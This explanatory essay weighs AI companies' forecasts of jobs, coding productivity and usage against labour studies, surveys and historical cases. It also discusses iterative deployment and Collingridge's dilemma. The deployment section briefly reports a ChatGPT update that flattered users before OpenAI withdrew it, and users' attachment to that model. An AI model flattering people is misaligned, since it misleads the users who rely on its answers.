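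Ganguli and colleagues listed profit and prestige among the incentives for building large models, and noted that an impressive model can help a company recruit researchers. A forecast of a dramatic ability probably attracts more attention than a forecast that people will ask how to word an email, even if the second use turns out to be far more common.

AI companies also have unusual power to make their forecasts come true, because they can change a product for all its users overnight. If OpenAI had forecast in March 2026 that pictures and other media would be ChatGPT's fastest-growing use that summer, it would have been right, but mostly because it knew when it would release its new image generator.

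## How to weigh an AI company's forecast of its effects

An AI company controls its chatbot, but a law firm decides how to organise its own work and how many graduates to hire. AI's effects on jobs and productivity depend on decisions like these, so an AI company can understand its product very well and still forecast those effects wrongly.

Anyone deciding how much to rely on such a forecast can ask six questions:

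1. What kind of forecast is it: one of capability, diffusion, use or effects?
2. Does it have a date and a measure?
3. How accurate have the company and others like it been with forecasts of that kind?
4. What does the company gain if people believe it, and what does the company know that outsiders don't?
5. What were outsiders forecasting at about the same time?
6. What would it cost to act on the forecast if it is wrong, or to ignore it if it is right?

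Some statements about AI's effects are scenarios, which become forecasts only when somebody says how likely they are. In September 2026 Anthropic described how the US job market might look under three levels of disruption. Jassem (2026) reported this under the headline *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, which gives one outcome and no probability.

The last question often matters more than whether the forecast is right. Suppose a government could prepare an emergency wage insurance scheme for $1 billion, and the scheme would prevent $40 billion of harm if mass unemployment came. Preparing it is worthwhile if the chance of mass unemployment is above 1 in 40, or 2.5%, so someone who thinks the company is probably exaggerating could still support it. A $20 billion scheme with the same benefit would need a chance above 50%, so the government would have to trust the forecast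 a good deal to justify it.

### The companies' record so far

AI company leaders have a fairly good record of predicting what AI will be able to do. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had expected slightly faster progress. Todd suggests that something the leaders expected within six months has usually taken between six and 18 months.

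Some of the outsiders' forecasts were far off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar reward. The median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

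Most outside forecasters predicted AI's effects better than the companies did. They expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. The deadlines for the companies' boldest forecasts about jobs haven't arrived, so nobody can yet say whether the companies' good record in predicting capability extends to effects.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much worse impression. By September 2026 it had graded five forecasts and found one correct. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and three of its four misses had deadlines in 2025. The site would count a forecast that came true a few months late as a miss, while Todd would treat it as fairly accurate.

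### Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs

The best-known forecast of AI's effect on jobs appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025. In the journalists' paraphrase of an interview, Dario Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. The closest direct quotation describes a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs".

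Amodei put part of the forecast in his own words in a January 2026 essay, writing that AI "will disrupt" half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). "Will" is firmer than "could", but "disrupt" is much weaker than "wipe out". AI has disrupted a junior lawyer's job if she now checks its summaries instead of writing her own, but she still has the job. The deadline also moved from May 2030 to January 2031.

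This forecast of effects depends on a forecast of diffusion. Amodei told Axios that firms would move from using AI to help their staff to having it do the work, in "as little as a couple of years or less". The unemployment figure is easy to check because the US government publishes the rate every month. The jobs figure is harder to check because no official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs, and two scorers could reasonably define them differently.

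The fastest version of the 2025 forecast was wrong, since its date has passed and unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). The slowest version could still prove right, but unemployment would have to rise by about 1.5 percentage points a year to reach 10% by May 2030. It rose faster than that between 2007 and 2009, when it doubled from 5% to 10% in less than two years.

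The word "could" makes Amodei's warning harder to score than its long horizon does. He gave no probability, so unemployment of 4% in 2030 wouldn't strictly contradict him. It would still be fair to count that outcome against the warning, because he wanted governments to act on it.

It is unclear what Anthropic gains from Dario Amodei's warning about job losses. The warning makes the company's product sound powerful, and he gave it in an interview after a day on stage promoting new models. But he also proposed a tax on AI companies' revenue, perhaps 3%, and pointed out that this was against his own economic interest. In May 2026, on stage with the head of JPMorgan Chase, he sounded more hopeful, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people's work may expand around the remaining 10%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, thought Amodei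 might have learned something new, or might have found the old message too damaging while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon. A month later, Amodei was again warning of lasting job losses.

Anthropic's private data doesn't explain Amodei's warning very well, because the company's economist, Peter McCrory, has the same data and is less worried. McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he didn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher in a year, "at least not because of AI". Amodei may know more about unreleased models, however. The two forecasts are also compatible, since unemployment could stay low until July 2027 and then climb quickly.

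### What the labour studies found

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, provide the strongest evidence that AI is hurting some beginners. They used payroll records from the firm ADP and found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

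The 19% is the fall in young people's employment in the exposed occupations relative to the others between November 2022 and June 2026. Their employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. Roughly half of the gap is growth in the other occupations, so the 19% is not the share of jobs that disappeared, though it is easy to misread that way.

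The gap had been 15% in July 2025. If it kept widening at the same pace, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, well short of half. The comparison is crude because the study's age group and occupations don't match Amodei's category, and a trend over 11 months could easily change. Still, the process would have to speed up for his forecast to come true.

The gap grew mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. This may explain why McCrory found no rise in unemployment among exposed workers. US statistics usually classify unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't assigned to any occupation.

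Brynjolfsson and colleagues are cautious about whether AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it is concentrated where people use AI to automate work. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before many people used generative AI, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

Evidence from other countries points the same way but is weaker. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to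 AI, so something else was at least partly responsible there.

Firms may also not have used AI enough yet for its full effect to show. The French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that researchers can't determine the total effect, because firms' adoption is still modest and too little time has passed. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed some 7,000 French firms early that year. Two thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, but only 31% of the users had already seen productivity gains. The firms expected larger gains and a moderate fall in employment over the next three years. Of all the firms, 38% said the main obstacle to using AI more was a lack of use cases, which means that many employers don't know what to use the technology for either.

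The evidence so far supports the part of Amodei's warning that said beginners in offices would suffer first. It doesn't support his numbers.

### Forecasts about programming

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that his company and others would probably have an AI that year that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer". Two months later Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Zuckerberg was forecasting a capability, and Amodei was forecasting the share of code that AI would write. Neither said that programmers would become several times more productive, though people often read the forecasts that way.

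Amodei's forecast was wrong for programmers as a whole. At the end of 2024, AI helped write only about a third of new software functions in the United States, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. That share would have had to nearly triple in nine months for the forecast to be right.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compares those who took up AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. It reports that developers made 40% more "commits", or saved batches of changes, with tools that complete a line of code, 140% more once they also had agents they could direct step by step, and 180% more once they had agents that worked alone.

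Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan, the developers started 50% more projects and released 30% more software. On four large app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total app use.

Quartz also reports that, in the study, the latest tools increased lines of code by 741%. (Quartz puts the rise in releases at 20%, possibly because it uses a different measure.) At that rate, a developer who used to write 100 lines a day would now produce 841. If she still writes 100 by hand, AI writes 88% of her code, or more if she writes fewer. Amodei's 90% is about right for developers like her, but they release only 20–30% more software.

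The likely reason is that people have to decide what to build, review the code and approve the release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula for production shows what this implies. Let *A* and *H* be the amounts of AI and human effort, both equal to 1 at the start, and suppose for illustration that the two have equal weight:

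output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling *A* raises output by 21%. Increasing *A* without limit raises it by only 26%, because human effort stays the same. But if AI learned to do the reviewing and approving as well, the 26% cap would no longer apply, and a forecast that looks too high this year could turn out too low.

Developers who adopt a new tool may already have been about to get busier, which would exaggerate the tool's effect. Random assignment avoids this problem. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company gave an AI coding assistant to a random selection of their developers. Those developers completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error that runs from about 6% to 46%. The experiments covered only the simplest kind of tool and counted tasks, not released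 products.

Companies that sell coding tools could run similar experiments with every new version. They already have the records, and a forecast such as "teams with this tool will release 40% more software within six months than teams without it" would be easy to score. Buyers can learn very little about a tool's value from a claim about the share of code that AI writes.

### What insiders and outsiders expect

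Two surveys offer the best available comparison of an AI company's expectations with other people's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) asked Anthropic's staff and US adults mostly the same questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked a panel of outsiders about a different milestone.

| Who and when | Question | Answer |
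|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, August | Could AI make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 91% yes |
| US adults, August | The same | 39% yes |
| Anthropic staff, August | How much of your own work could AI do by 2030? | 75% on average |
| US workers, August | The same | 28% on average |
| AI experts, April–May | When will AI beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it does so this century? | 2050 (median) |
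| Superforecasters, April–May | The same | 2047 (median) |

The staff and expert forecasts in the table are for different milestones. Staff were typically predicting one brilliant discovery by 2030, which is much easier than what experts typically predicted for 2050, beating most professionals at everything from tax law to teaching. Someone could give both answers without contradiction, so the table doesn't show that staff expect in 2030 what experts expect in 2050.

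Amodei's January 2026 essay addresses a question closer to the panel's. He wrote that we may have AI "more capable than everyone" in one or two years. That is about twenty years earlier than the panel's forecast, though he was describing a possibility and his standard is slightly different.

Anthropic's staff also have different jobs from US workers in general. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said AI had cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff. Many of the staff write code, which AI does unusually well. Both groups could be right about their own work, but the staff's answers would still be a poor guide to how much time AI saves in a hospital or a school.

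The survey method probably widened the gap between the two groups a little. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the report, gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. Only the adults could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the percentages exclude them. When the pollster asked a new sample of US adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%.

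In both groups, people who thought AI would do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues take this as a sign that the groups disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. Todd's comparison favours the insiders on that question. But the programming study is a reason to think both groups may be wrong to expect unemployment to follow closely from capability.

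Outside forecasts also go out of date quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) had not expected this. Until then, the most bullish of them had given even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. In November they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had answered half a year earlier, so some of its members might now answer differently.

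In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept much of the companies' view of AI's capability but not the effects that companies infer from it. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Two of them made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

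The slow conversion of factories to electric power and the small rise in software releases both support the argument made by Kapoor and his colleagues. Their argument is weaker where nobody has to reorganise. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, and people were asking it for personal advice long before any institution had a policy on it. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, an AI company's forecasts will tend to predict changes in offices and hospitals too early, but not necessarily changes in private life. A rapid fall in office employment while firms' procedures stayed much the same would be good evidence against their argument.

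### The argument from history

Sceptics sometimes dismiss AI companies' forecasts by pointing to the past. Their argument usually goes like this:

1. Developers of earlier technologies misjudged how people would use them.
2. AI companies are like those developers in the ways that matter.
3. Therefore their forecasts of AI's impact deserve little trust.

Most earlier developers named the eventual main use of their technology, and their mistakes were mostly in how they ranked the uses. Their record therefore justifies more doubt about a developer's priorities than about its ability to foresee uses.

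AI companies resemble the earlier developers in that they need investors, as Marconi's company did, and the largest effects they predict depend on changes in other organisations. But they can find out much faster how customers use their products. The resemblance is therefore closer for forecasts of effects on employers than for forecasts of everyday chatbot use.

The conclusion also extends from uses to effects, where the historical evidence for scepticism is stronger than sceptics usually claim. Wise found that predictions of effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. A forecast of effects depends on forecasts of capability, diffusion and use, any of which can be wrong. If each of the three has a 70% chance of being about right, independently of the others, the chance that all three are is 0.7³, or about 34%.

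"Little trust", however, can mean that the real effect will probably be smaller than the company says, or that it could be much smaller or much larger. History mostly supports the second reading. IBM got more than three times as many orders for the 701 as it expected, and OpenAI's staff underestimated ChatGPT's first-week use by at least a factor of ten. Other developers expected too much, such as AT&T's John Carty, who looked forward to the telephone bringing about universal brotherhood. Someone who thinks a forecast of 20% may be off by a factor of four in either direction should consider 80% as well as 5%.

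Greater uncertainty in a forecast can be a reason to prepare more. Suppose the harm from job losses grows with the square of their size, because laid-off workers have more trouble finding new jobs when there are many of them. If 10% of jobs are sure to be lost, the harm is 100 units. If losses of 5% and 15% are equally likely, the harm is either 25 or 225 units, an average of 125. The expected job loss is 10% in both cases, but the expected harm is greater when the forecast is less certain.

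A company's forecast can also be badly wrong because it leaves something out. OpenAI's early lists of misuse didn't mention lonely teenagers, so a reader who halved or doubled every listed risk would still have missed that one. Ignoring companies' forecasts altogether also means relying on a forecast. For example, a government that does nothing about AI and jobs is assuming that nothing much will happen.

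### Releasing products in stages

OpenAI has long argued that it doesn't need to foresee everything. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), it wrote that it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology, so learning from real-world use was essential. Under its policy of iterative deployment, the company releases a product in stages, watches how people use it and makes corrections. It has also argued that gradual release gives everyone else time to adapt.

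This is a sensible response to a poor record of ranking uses, and it has worked at times. OpenAI had underrated medical spam and found out about it from its customers. In April 2025 it noticed within days that a ChatGPT update flattered people, and withdrew the update. A committee of experts probably would not have produced such detailed information beforehand.

But someone still has to decide what to look for. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before it released that update.

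Small early stages can also miss rare harms. Suppose a product seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 1,000 users has about a 1% chance of including at least one case, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 users. At the same rate, the product would seriously harm 8,000 people if it had the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in October 2025. A three-month trial of any size will miss harm that takes two years to develop.

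A company can't reverse some harms after it notices them. OpenAI could withdraw the update that made its model too flattering because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. But nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded, and no correction helps someone who has died. A company therefore needs at least a rough forecast of such harms before release.

Other harms don't appear in a company's records. A propagandist can run a model on his own machine, and a chatbot's logs can't show that a firm decided not to hire a graduate. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that it had lacked information about Claude's effects outside users' sessions, and it has begun surveying users to learn about them. These surveys will still miss many of the people who lost work because others use Claude. Payroll records like ADP's are a better way to look for them.

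People may also form habits before anyone knows whether the habits are harmful. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model that had flattered people, with a newer one. So many users complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Some users had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend, which made it harder to change than it would have been a year earlier.

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes the general problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows which changes it needs. By the time its harms are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, in 1974, when the ARPANET linked a few dozen computers, its builders could have required proof of who had sent an email. Thirty years later, engineers had to add such checks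 to a system used worldwide.

Iterative deployment reduces the first half of the dilemma because a company learns about harms sooner. It can make the second half worse because each stage adds people who depend on the product. OpenAI hopes that gradual release will let society adapt, but this has the same drawback, since adapting to a product includes coming to rely on it.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that would be easy to correct if they proved mistaken, rather than relying on better forecasts, which he didn't think would solve the problem. An AI company could do this by keeping old versions of a product available for comparison, limiting how long a new feature runs before a review, and stating before each stage of a rollout which results would make it stop. An employer could keep hiring and training some beginners until it knew whether AI could replace them.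 Doing so would waste a few salaries if the forecast of mass automation proved right, but if the firm stopped hiring in 2026 and the forecast proved wrong, it would have no one with five years' experience in 2031.
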